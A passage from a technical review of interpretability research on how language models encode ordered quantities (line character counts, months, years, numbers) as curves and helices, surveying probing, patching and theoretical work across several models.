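Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't check these results directly. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (February 2026), Sinii and Balagansky reported a partial reproduction in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes for the character count at every layer of seven models. They also measured how often models from most of the same families predicted a newline where one was due.

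| Model | Layer with the best probe | *R*² of that probe | Variance of the mean vectors in three components | Newlines predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% across the family |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 78% |
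| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | 64–75% across the family |

Most of the models represent character counts in order along a smooth curve. Larger models aren't always better at predicting newlines. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of them, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky think this is probably because the models' training data contained different amounts of formatted text.

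However, a higher probe *R*² does not always go with better line breaking. The two Pythia models have almost the same *R*², but the larger one predicts newlines far more often. To break lines, a model also has to compare the count with the line width and anticipate the next word. Gemma-3-4B belongs to a family that predicts newlines well, but the best linear probe explains only about half the variance in its character count. The model may store the count in a form that a single linear probe recovers poorly, or it may use other cues.

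Sinii and Balagansky disagree with the original study on several points. The best layer is never one of the first two in their models, whereas a linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku is already very accurate after layer 1. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the representation kept sharpening up to layer 3, the last layer in that comparison, which reduces this conflict. But no open model in the table comes close to Haiku's *R*² of 0.985 at any layer.

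The open models' curves are also simpler. Three components capture at least 94% of the variance in every open model except GPT-2, while Haiku needs six to reach 95%. In the open models, the next three components usually show a less consistent pattern. Haiku may distinguish counts more finely, but the data also differed, as Gurnee and colleagues used many line widths and Sinii and Balagansky used only one.

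The web version, published by T-Tech, also measures how the curve turns in its first two components. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it completes a turn about every 155 characters, close to the width of the text. Testing other widths would show whether this period is a property of the model or only reflects the range of counts the researchers supplied. Sinii and Balagansky also used SAEs for Llama and Gemma and found features that each respond most to a particular part of the line, as in Haiku. They did not look for boundary heads or test whether changing the curve changes the model's output.

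*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, November 2026) added such tests, using Llama 3.1 8B on text wrapped at widths up to 300 characters. The best linear probe was again at layer 5, with an *R*² of 0.86, and three components captured 96.8% of the variance in the mean vectors. As the count rises, two of these components trace a circle and the third increases almost steadily, so together they form a helix. Removing the three components made the model's line breaks much less accurate, but removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

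Todd and colleagues then asked whether a cleaner helix would help. They trained a small addition to an early part of the model's weights to move the mean vector for each count towards a point on an ideal helix:

(cos 2π*v*/*T*, sin 2π*v*/*T*, *v*/*T*)

Here *v* is the count and *T* is the number of characters per turn. Each helix is rotated and scaled to fit the one the model already has. A second term in the training objective controlled how widely tokens with the same count spread around their mean. Although this training never rewarded correct line breaks, the average distance between the model's line breaks and the correct width fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it further, to 4.6.

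Another experiment complicates the inference that a better helix gives better line breaks. Todd and colleagues copied just the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying activations from later layers, or from a different low-dimensional subspace, recovered much of the improvement.

Ordinary training also barely changed the helix. The share of variance explained by an ideal helix rose from 69% to 73%, compared with 93% after training on the helix itself. The helix is apparently necessary for breaking lines well, but most of the model's errors come from elsewhere. Training on the helix must have improved other parts of the computation as a side effect. This is consistent with the patching result in Haiku, which showed that moving the count to a different value changes the decision but did not show that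 a cleaner version of the same value improves it.

This use of several heads with different offsets closely resembles a mechanism in a larger open model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words, ending in a given word. They found three attention heads in layer 18 that respond at different stages of the sentence, the last of them most strongly near the end. The same heads are active when a prompt contains several random strings of equal length and the model has to end another string at that length.

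In that second task, the model stores the length of each earlier string at the mark that closes it. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with ones from shorter strings, and the model ended the new string at about the shorter length. The heads' keys for string length and their queries for current position both lie on curves, and they match best where position equals length. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this confirmation is not entirely independent, but it concerns a different model and tasks other than wrapping text.

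### Other ordered quantities

Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing and the baseball-seam shape in Haiku's representation of row and column numbers in tables. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reported mixed results from a broader test in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The test used four tasks: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, where a token lies in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number.

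In all three models, a single principal component captured more than 90% of the variance among the mean vectors for bracket depth and for table columns. Indentation needed two or three components to reach that share, and table rows needed between one and four, depending on the model. Order of magnitude needed four or five, and its mean vectors showed no clear sequence along them.

Bassi and Tomar describe the first two cases as replications of the curve for character counts. But nearly all the variance in these cases is in one component, so the points lie close to a straight line, unlike those for Haiku's character count. Even a straight line is doubtful for bracket depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the mean vectors for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, while the vector for depth 0 points elsewhere, so the main component may largely separate depth 0 from all the others. The probes for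 bracket depth also reached at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new examples.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity produces a clean one-dimensional pattern when the model can work it out from the current token alone, and a more complicated one when the model has to combine information from several positions. Bracket depth fits this explanation poorly, since an opening bracket looks the same at depth 2 as at depth 7. Haiku's character count also depends on every token since the last newline, yet its curve is smooth and orderly.

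To look for the kind of computation boundary heads perform, Bassi and Tomar gave each attention head a "twist" score, which measures how much the head's query matrix changes the pattern of distances between mean vectors. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. The high-scoring Qwen heads kept the indentation levels roughly in order. For orders of magnitude, Qwen heads scored almost as high but scrambled the order.

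The score shows that the models treat these quantities differently, but it doesn't detect the rotation that boundary heads use, because a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged and would score zero. Testing for a boundary head requires adding a second quantity, such as the line width, and checking that the two match at an offset.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three leading components of a token's activation vector with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of their probe fell from 94.7% to 28.2%, while swapping random directions barely changed the accuracy. They acknowledge that this does not show that the model uses these components.

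Large counts may be especially difficult. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with around 30 billion parameters that counted well at first but failed as the numbers grew. The mean vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts, which resembles the widening ranges in Haiku. A linear probe could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong, so the information was present.

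### When the curve appears in training

These studies examine only fully trained models, so they cannot show whether the curve forms before, while or after a model learns to break lines. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari examined this by training a small transformer on synthetic text with a fixed line width.

The network went through a phase change, an abrupt shift in what it had learned, when an ordered, one-dimensional representation of the count emerged at the same time as accurate line breaks. Early in training, removing the subspace that would later hold the count had no effect. As the representation approached its final shape, the same removal increasingly harmed the network's predictions and suppressed line breaks. This growing effect is better evidence than the timing alone that the network relied on the representation. But the line width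 never varied, so the network didn't have to learn the comparison that boundary heads make in Haiku.

Chaudhari explains the abruptness as an escape from a saddle point, where the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is nearly level but rises in some directions and falls in others. Training can stay near such a point for a long time before the loss drops. Two signs of this appeared during the phase change. The updates to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in at least one direction. The transition was also slower when the network started with smaller weights.

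## Is the curve caused by lack of room or by the training data?

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve by the model's need to represent nearby counts similarly and distant counts distinctly in only a few dimensions. This explanation assumes which values should be similar. That is reasonable for a character count, where small errors do little harm. It is harder to see why a language model should represent March and April similarly, since predicting "April" where the text has "March" is just as wrong as predicting "October".

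Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the pattern to the training text. Words for times or places occur near each other more often when the times or places themselves are close, and the harmonics of these co-occurrence frequencies appear in the learned vectors. The proof concerns word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word, that simple algorithms such as word2vec learn from which words occur together. Whether the result also holds for language models has to be tested by experiment.

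### From word counts to harmonics

Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and let *P*ᵢ be the overall frequency of word *i*. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The matrix *M* measures the excess:

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

The entry for two words is 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, and −0.67 if they appear together half as often as chance predicts.

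Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec in effect fits vectors so that their dot products are as close as possible to the entries of *M*. As with the similarity matrix for character counts, the best solution keeps as many of the leading eigenvectors as there are dimensions. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is the eigenvector's entry for that word times the square root of the eigenvalue. If there are enough dimensions and *M* has no negative eigenvalues, the dot products between the twelve month vectors reproduce the months' block of *M*.

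The theory's main assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on how far apart the two words lie. January and February should then have the same entry as June and July. Because the year wraps around, the block of *M* for the months is circulant, like the matrix for counts on a circle. The month vectors are therefore sums of harmonics, and the rate at which the entries fall with distance determines only the amplitudes.

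In Wikipedia the fall is roughly exponential. Let position *x* run from −1 to 1 around the loop, so that a year has length 2, and let *s* be the distance over which the excess falls by a factor of *e*. A mention of January near April may refer to the same year or to the next one, so the total adds up contributions from every lap. For a loop with many evenly spaced words, this turns the sum for each eigenvalue into an integral over the whole line:

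*a*ₙ² = ∫ *e*^(−|*x*|/*s*) cos(π*nx*) d*x* = 2*s* / (1 + *s*²π²*n*²)

For *s* = 0.5, or three months, the squared amplitudes of the first three harmonics are 0.288, 0.092 and 0.043. The first harmonic holds 54% of the variance, the second 17% and the third 8%. A plot of the first two principal components shows a circle. The third component is one of the second harmonic's sine-cosine pair, so it rises and falls twice a year. Adding it to the plot bends the circle into a saddle.

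Years don't wrap around, so their block of *M* is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve this case using a property of the exponential. If *f*(*x*) is *e*^(−|*x*|/*s*), then *f* − *s*²*f*″ is zero everywhere except for a spike at *x* = 0. Every eigenvector therefore satisfies the equation of a mass on a spring, up to a constant that comes from subtracting the mean. The solutions are sines and cosines, and the two ends of the range determine which frequencies are possible.

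The squared amplitude is still 2*s*/(1 + *s*²*k*²), but *k* is no longer a whole multiple of π. For *s* = 0.5, the first three coordinates go through 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 cycles over the range, with squared amplitudes of 0.43, 0.25 and 0.13. Each frequency now has one coordinate instead of a sine and cosine pair. If a network keeps only a few of these coordinates, no rotation can slide the curve exactly along itself.

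### Tests on Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues computed *M* for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart in 2.7 billion words of text. They fitted the width *s* to these counts and used it to predict the embeddings. The predicted curves closely match the embeddings of the months and of the years 1700 to 2020. The curves also have the same shape as the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, at the end of prompts such as "In the year 1776".

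Some departures from the theory have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades over successive layers when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. Gemma also tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors, and the similarity matrix has extra bands that could be mistaken for ringing.

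The assumption about eigenvalues fails badly, since the real matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. The theory therefore predicts the wrong overall size for the amplitudes, although it predicts their ratios and the frequencies well. A weaker assumption, that the positive and negative parts of *M* are each translation-symmetric, is enough to predict the harmonics and also fits the data.

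A match in shape doesn't prove that Gemma's curve comes from word counts. An experiment on word embeddings, though, does change the counts.

### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues edited the statistics so that every pair of months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance, which set the months' block of *M* to zero. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, the months (leaving out May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original counts. This suggests that the circle doesn't come only from months appearing near other months.

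The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears with December more than with August, and "beach", which does the opposite. Suppose every seasonal word is most common around a particular time of year. How often two such words appear together then depends only on the gap between their peak times, so the co-occurrences of the whole seasonal vocabulary form one large circulant matrix. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, so when the vocabulary is large, the 144 entries changed by the edit are too few to disturb the leading harmonics.

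In a smaller test, the edited months and just ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not help. The error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of seasonal words, so using four times as many halved it.

Lack of room is also part of the explanation based on training data. The months form a circle again only because the embedding has fewer dimensions than words. With as many dimensions as words, it could reproduce the edited entries, including the zeros. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, it keeps mainly the patterns that many words share, including the time of year.

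### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study what distances along the curve mean, but leave open what causes the curve. They first assume that each value has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. The directions then form an open path if the quantity has two ends, or a closed loop if it is cyclic.

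Their second assumption is that the cosine similarity of two nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function of *D*², the squared distance between them. When *D* is small, the similarity is about 1 − *cD*² for some constant *c*, and unit vectors with that similarity are √(2*c*) *D* apart. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that the length of the curve between any two values is √(2*c*) times the distance between them. The length therefore recovers the original scale however the curve bends.

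An exactly exponential similarity breaks the second assumption because it has a sharp peak at zero. Halving the step between values then shortens the step between vectors by a factor of only √2, so the measured length keeps growing as the steps get finer. But a sum of a few harmonics has a rounded peak, so the theorem applies again once a network drops the higher harmonics.

Modell and colleagues tested the idea on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using vectors that Engels and colleagues had extracted with an SAE. The years lie along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years are further apart, so lengths along the curve are not proportional to the number of years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and replacing each year by the logarithm of 2019 minus the year gives a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six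 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

This stretching is hard to reconcile with plain translation symmetry, in which every one-year step is the same. The symmetry might hold on a logarithmic scale, but Modell and colleagues chose that scale after the plain one had failed, so the good fit is only suggestive. The stretching doesn't favour either explanation. It could come from the training data, because text may separate recent years more sharply than old ones, or from lack of room, because an efficient code of the kind Kriegeskorte and Wei describe would give more length to the most common values.

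### Chords and stars

If statistics shape the vectors, data with a different symmetry should give a different shape. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) predict the shape for any group of symmetries, meaning any set of moves that leaves the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. For the months, the moves are shifts around the year, and the embedding consists of harmonics. Every other group has its own basic patterns, called irreducible representations, which take the place of the harmonics.

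For example, the statistics of chords in Bach's chorales barely change under transposition or under inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. The matrix of these statistics for the 24 major and minor chords has 300 independent entries. Imposing both symmetries reduces these to 19, which account for 82% of the variation. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor, each in circle-of-fifths order. The predicted and actual positions of the chords have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

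C sits next to G on this circle, although its neighbour on a keyboard is C sharp. A rule that neighbours should be alike can't predict this order unless we know which chords count as neighbours, and here the music determines that.

The third case is the night sky. Earlier work found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues predicted that later components would show finer patterns, called spherical harmonics, just as faster harmonics follow the circle of months. Five of the seven models in that earlier work show these patterns in the expected order.

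They also looked for the sphere in text. In four stargazing guides, 131,000 tokens in total, the objects' embeddings had an average cosine of 0.55 with their true positions. The average was 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 in Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large had no trace of the objects' positions in the sky, because the names mostly referred to other things. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text would close the gap with Mistral.

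Storan and colleagues picked the guides from 24 astronomy books by checking whether word counts correlated with positions in the sky, so the guides are weaker evidence than they seem. The chords are a better test, but the theory still covers only families of words whose statistics have at least an approximate symmetry, which many families lack.

### What happens when room grows

Prieto and colleagues tested how the geometry depends on room, which neither the edited Wikipedia counts nor the chords show. They trained small autoencoders, similar to the 2022 toy model, on 12 on/off features that stood for the months, with neighbouring months tending to be on together. They varied the number of dimensions and kept the data the same.

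A linear autoencoder kept the leading principal components at every size. With a ReLU, the result depended on the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Arrangement of the 12 features with a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | The circular pattern, as in the linear network |
| 6 to 10 | Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions |
| 12 | A perpendicular direction for each feature |

Six dimensions have room for six such pairs, and the ReLU removes the interference within each pair, so neighbouring months no longer have to overlap. The correlations in the data stayed the same, so they can't determine the geometry by themselves.

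The circle is useful when the network has few dimensions because interference between correlated features can help. The value read out for a feature is its true value times the squared length of its vector, plus interference from the other features. If the data vary in no more directions than the network has dimensions, the interference in the best linear solution exactly fills the gap between the first term and the true value. With 12 months evenly spaced around a circle, each month would contribute a sixth of its own readout, and interference from the other months would contribute the remaining five sixths.

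Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, also favours the circle because its vectors are short. In that example their squared lengths add up to 2, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires vectors of about length one, for a total near 12.

The same thing happens with real text. Prieto and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions to record which of 10,000 words appear in passages of Wikipedia, and its representations of the months formed a circle. When "Christmas" was the only input, the autoencoder's output for it was 0.2 instead of the correct 1, but interference from other words improved the output in 81% of the passages that contained it. As they added dimensions, the circle of months faded sooner than the ordering of the Roman numerals from one to ten. Lack of room and correlated data were both necessary for the circle in these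 networks.

### Circles from the task

Prieto and colleagues also found circles and maps in networks whose inputs were uncorrelated. One network learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number appeared more often with its neighbours than with other numbers. The network had 100 dimensions for 113 numbers, nearly one for each, though it was trained with strong weight decay. Its embeddings still contained circles. A second network learned the compass direction from one American city to another, and its embeddings contained a map on which a linear probe could place cities it had not seen (*R*² = 0.98).

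The network needs sines and cosines to work out the answer in the addition task, and coordinates in the city task, so these are value-coding features. Removing the directions that held them cut accuracy from 100% to 3% on addition and from 98% to 22% on cities. Keeping only those directions left accuracy at 94% on addition and 93% on cities.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably belongs with these two cases. The model computes this count to compare it with the line width. No token gives a line's character count, so there are no statistics on how often a count of 42 appears near a count of 43, and the theorem about word embeddings doesn't apply. The data account might be extended to cover this case, because nearby tokens have nearby counts and call for similar predictions.

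A model can represent months in a circle but make little use of that circle in a task. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle at the input word, but it answers "What is six months after August?" by ordinary base-10 addition and converts the sum back to a circular form in its late layers. A circle learned from word statistics in the training data might well go unused like this.

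Training on a task can still reshape the vectors. When Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on month arithmetic, only the sum's harmonics with periods of 2, 5 and 10 sharpened. Decimal addition uses a period of ten, though nothing in the calendar repeats every ten months.

### Why the path bends and why similarity rings

The packing account and the data account use nearly the same mathematics. Both start from a matrix of similarities and keep its largest eigenvalues. In the packing account, the matrix represents what the network needs to tell apart, while in the data account it represents what appears together in the training text. The two accounts don't conflict over most of the evidence above, because they explain different things.

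A path can bend even when the network has unlimited dimensions. Suppose that, in such a network, the similarity between two years falls by 10% with each year between them. The cosine between one step of the path and the next is then −0.05, so the path turns by about 93° at every year. For comparison, a plain circle of 150 counts turns by 2.4° at each count. Despite the sharp turns, the similarity in this example falls steadily as the years get further apart and never becomes negative.

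Modell and colleagues suggest that such bends might be useful even when a network has room to spare. Later layers read a representation largely through linear functions. If a count *z* lies on a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall with *z*. A neuron that should respond to counts near 45 needs a readout with a peak, such as −(*z* − 45)². This readout becomes linear if the network stores *z*² as a second coordinate. Each further power of *z* lets linear readouts compute more functions and bends the curve through another dimension.

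Ringing, by contrast, usually comes from leaving harmonics out. Take the exponential similarity on a loop and keep only the constant and the first two harmonics. At *s* = 0.5, the similarity falls to 0.335 at 142° and recovers only to 0.345 on the far side, a rebound too small to notice in a plot. At *s* = 0.1, it falls to −0.17 and recovers to 0.14. With every harmonic in place, neither curve would rise at all. Word statistics can thus produce ringing, but only with the help of a limit on dimensions, and the effect is much stronger if the text separates close neighbours sharply. (The repeated digits in Gemma's years are an exception, since there the similarity really does rise again.)

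Bends alone are therefore poor evidence for packing. The ringing in Haiku's count is better evidence that the model uses fewer dimensions than a band that sharp needs, but it doesn't show whether the data, the task or both determined how sharp the band is.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

One test would be to train several language models on the same text, varying only their width. If word statistics set the shape, the harmonics of the months should keep the same relative amplitudes as the model gets wider, and weak new ones should appear. If lack of room sets it, the relative amplitudes should change, or the circle should break up as it did in the networks with 12 features. Those networks only had to reproduce their input, so a language model might behave differently.

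A second test would make the text statistics conflict with the task. Researchers could rewrite a corpus so that the months and all the seasonal words co-occur as if the months came in a scrambled order, then add calendar questions whose answers follow the true order. The order of the months around the circle would then show which influence was stronger. The Wikipedia experiment showed that editing only the co-occurrences between months would not be enough.

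For the character count, a more useful experiment would change how much precision the task demands. A model could be trained on synthetic text where a line can end anywhere within ten characters of its limit. A rough count would then be good enough, while the token lengths and the range of counts would stay much the same. If the packing account is right, the faster harmonics should weaken. Training on text with randomly placed line breaks would reduce the demand for precision further, because the model would have little reason to count.

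Existing activations could also help answer this question. A loop gives pairs of coordinates that share a frequency, while exponential statistics over a range with two ends give coordinates that each have a different frequency. Gurnee and colleagues found that ordinary harmonics, which are paired, describe Haiku's count almost as well as principal components do, but they did not compare them with the unpaired frequencies. If the paired frequencies fit clearly better, that would suggest that the need to rotate the curve shaped it, since the model's boundary heads depend on that rotation.

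## When does a model compute with the curve?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads rotate one curve to compare it with another, so its line breaking depends on their curvature. A model can also use a curve more weakly, by reading a value from it and doing the rest of the computation elsewhere. Experiments on weekdays, months and ordinary numbers show the difference. For example, several models read a month from its circle, but at least one of them doesn't add months by rotating that circle.

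### Reading a day from a circle

Engels and colleagues wanted to find features that need more than one dimension without deciding in advance what those features would represent. They therefore defined such a feature using only the distribution of its coordinates, as one that can't be split into independent parts or parts that never occur together. More exactly, no rotation and shift may divide the coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*, that are independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), or that form a mixture, with *b* exactly zero on a separate set of the inputs.

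Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes. Their score for independence is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations. Their score for mixtures is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line.

To find candidates, they grouped SAE dictionary directions by cosine similarity, because an SAE tends to cover a circle with many overlapping directions. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on the two scores combined. The first principal component of such a group usually tracks intensity, and the circle appears in the next two, so the points lie on a cone.

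This definition is purely statistical, so it can't show whether a model uses the circle. Engels and colleagues tested that with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing, even though it has circles for both weekdays and months.

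In the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the activation vector at the starting day or month to a point on a circle. They then moved this point to the position of a different day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, which removed other traces of the original at that token. In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day or month. It usually worked better than copying only the first five principal components from such a prompt.

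Moving the point on the circle that the SAE found in Mistral also favours the new answer. At layer 8, it put the new answer's logit 2.0 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.6 for the fitted probe. When the researchers reused both at layer 6, the SAE's circle still gave a lead of 2.3, while the probe's gave none. This makes it less likely that the circle is an artefact of fitting a probe to these prompts.

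Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answers indicated that it uses the point's angle to determine the day. The circle also represents times between days. In a late layer, "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday than "Tuesday" does, and "very late on Tuesday" lies closer to Wednesday.

These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but they don't show how the model then adds two days. It could use a rotation or any other method that starts by identifying the day. One reason to doubt that it uses a rotation is that both models do no better than chance when the same problems are written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

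### Adding numbers by adding angles

For ordinary numbers, there is more direct evidence that models do arithmetic with curves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They model the vector for a number *a* as

*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …] with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

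The brackets hold nine coordinates: the number itself, and a sine and cosine for each of the four periods *T*. The matrix *C* gives each coordinate a direction in activation space. An ordinary helix has only one period, whereas this curve goes round four circles at different speeds. Position on the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and position on the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

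To add two numbers, the model can add their angles on each circle. For 27 + 38, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, 97.2° and 136.8° add up to 234°, the position of 65. Earlier researchers had found this method, called the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained on modular addition.

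When two numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding them means adding their angles. The formula for this multiplies coordinates of one point by coordinates of the other, which a purely linear layer can't do. A fixed matrix can rotate the circle by a fixed amount, but here the amount depends on the second number. Adding the two vectors gives a vector that points halfway between them, not to the sum of their angles.

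Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 7.2 at the best layer, compared with 8.3 for the complete original vector. Keeping the leading principal components of the original vector gave 6.1, and a curve made from powers of *a* gave 3.1.

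The most important comparison is with powers of *a*, whose curve also bends through several dimensions but doesn't repeat. The model therefore depends on the periodic bends in particular. The straight part of the helix contributes little, since the circles alone gave 6.8. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, which is evidence against the formula being so flexible that it could fit anything.

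The helix is less complete for other tasks. It did better than principal components when GPT-J subtracted 23 or worked out whether a number was odd or even, but worse for whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. The number vectors probably contain something else that GPT-J uses for those last three tasks.

GPT-J, which has 28 layers, does the addition in stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies the coordinates, so they infer the Clock algorithm from its inputs and outputs. Small networks can also learn a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which uses the same kind of circles. The helix for the sum fits Llama less well, and Kantamneni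 and Tegmark suspect that Llama also uses other methods.

The best line through GPT-J's number vectors fits them with an *R*² of 0.997. But for sums below 100, adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. The failure makes sense because, for the numbers 0 to 99, an *R*² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, and exact addition needs errors below a half.

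Circles lead to different errors. Suppose that each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the true sum, and that the four scores are added with equal weight. The right answer scores 4, an answer that is off by one scores 1.1, and an answer that is off by ten scores 3.8, because only the circle of period 100 distinguishes it from the right answer. GPT-J's wrong answers were exactly ten too low in 46% of cases and exactly ten too high in 28%. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry a digit, and the errors didn't fit that explanation.

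### Months in base ten

Llama-3.1-8B adds months using base-ten addition, rather than by turning a circle with a period of 12 as these two lines of research suggested a model would. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, traces the steps. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The addition happens around the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just before it, small subspaces at the last token hold the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after it, swapping in a different starting month no longer reliably changes the answer to match, and the answer has begun to appear. A probe reliably finds a circle for the answer at that token only from about layers 22 to 25, so the circle appears after the addition.

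In the most telling experiment, Feucht and colleagues patched the subspace that holds the answer to "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to output 14, the sum of 6 and 8 (August). Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them made the model output different numbers. The two sums would be the same point on a circle of period 12, so the model can't yet have reduced them to a month. Patching also worked in the other direction, where the vector for "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a month question with February.

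Sometimes the model output 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that adding months does not require the model to represent hundreds. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so the circles alone could not distinguish 14 from 114.

Llama's mistakes fit the same account. When asked to add up to 24 months, it was always right if the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time if the sum was larger. Rotating around a 12-month circle would not obviously make the step from December to January harder than any other. Patching also showed that Llama had often computed the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", even in month questions it got wrong.

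Layer 18 relies mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its feed-forward part. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that part cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form clusters that each handle one period. Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones, and removing just those two shifted probability from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers.

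These neurons may also supply part of the missing multiplication. Llama's feed-forward layers compute two values for each neuron and multiply them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value responds to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the amount to add. The rule for adding angles requires this kind of product. For ordinary addition, both values respond to both numbers, so the exact mechanism remains unclear.

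The base-ten circles can't be the whole explanation either. When Feucht and colleagues used probes trained on ordinary addition to set the angles in calendar questions, the answers moved to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, which suggests that other parts of the vector also influence the answer. They also have not worked out how the model converts 14 to February.

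Both sets of results can be right about the calendar circles, because Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month in early layers, before the addition, while Feucht and colleagues examined the addition itself. Llama can read August from the circle of months, treat it as 8, add with its base-ten circles and put the answer back on a circle of months. The model still computes with curves, but it adds with the ones it uses for numbers in general. It is unknown whether Mistral adds months the same way, since Feucht and colleagues studied only one model.

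### Why a straight step leaves the curve

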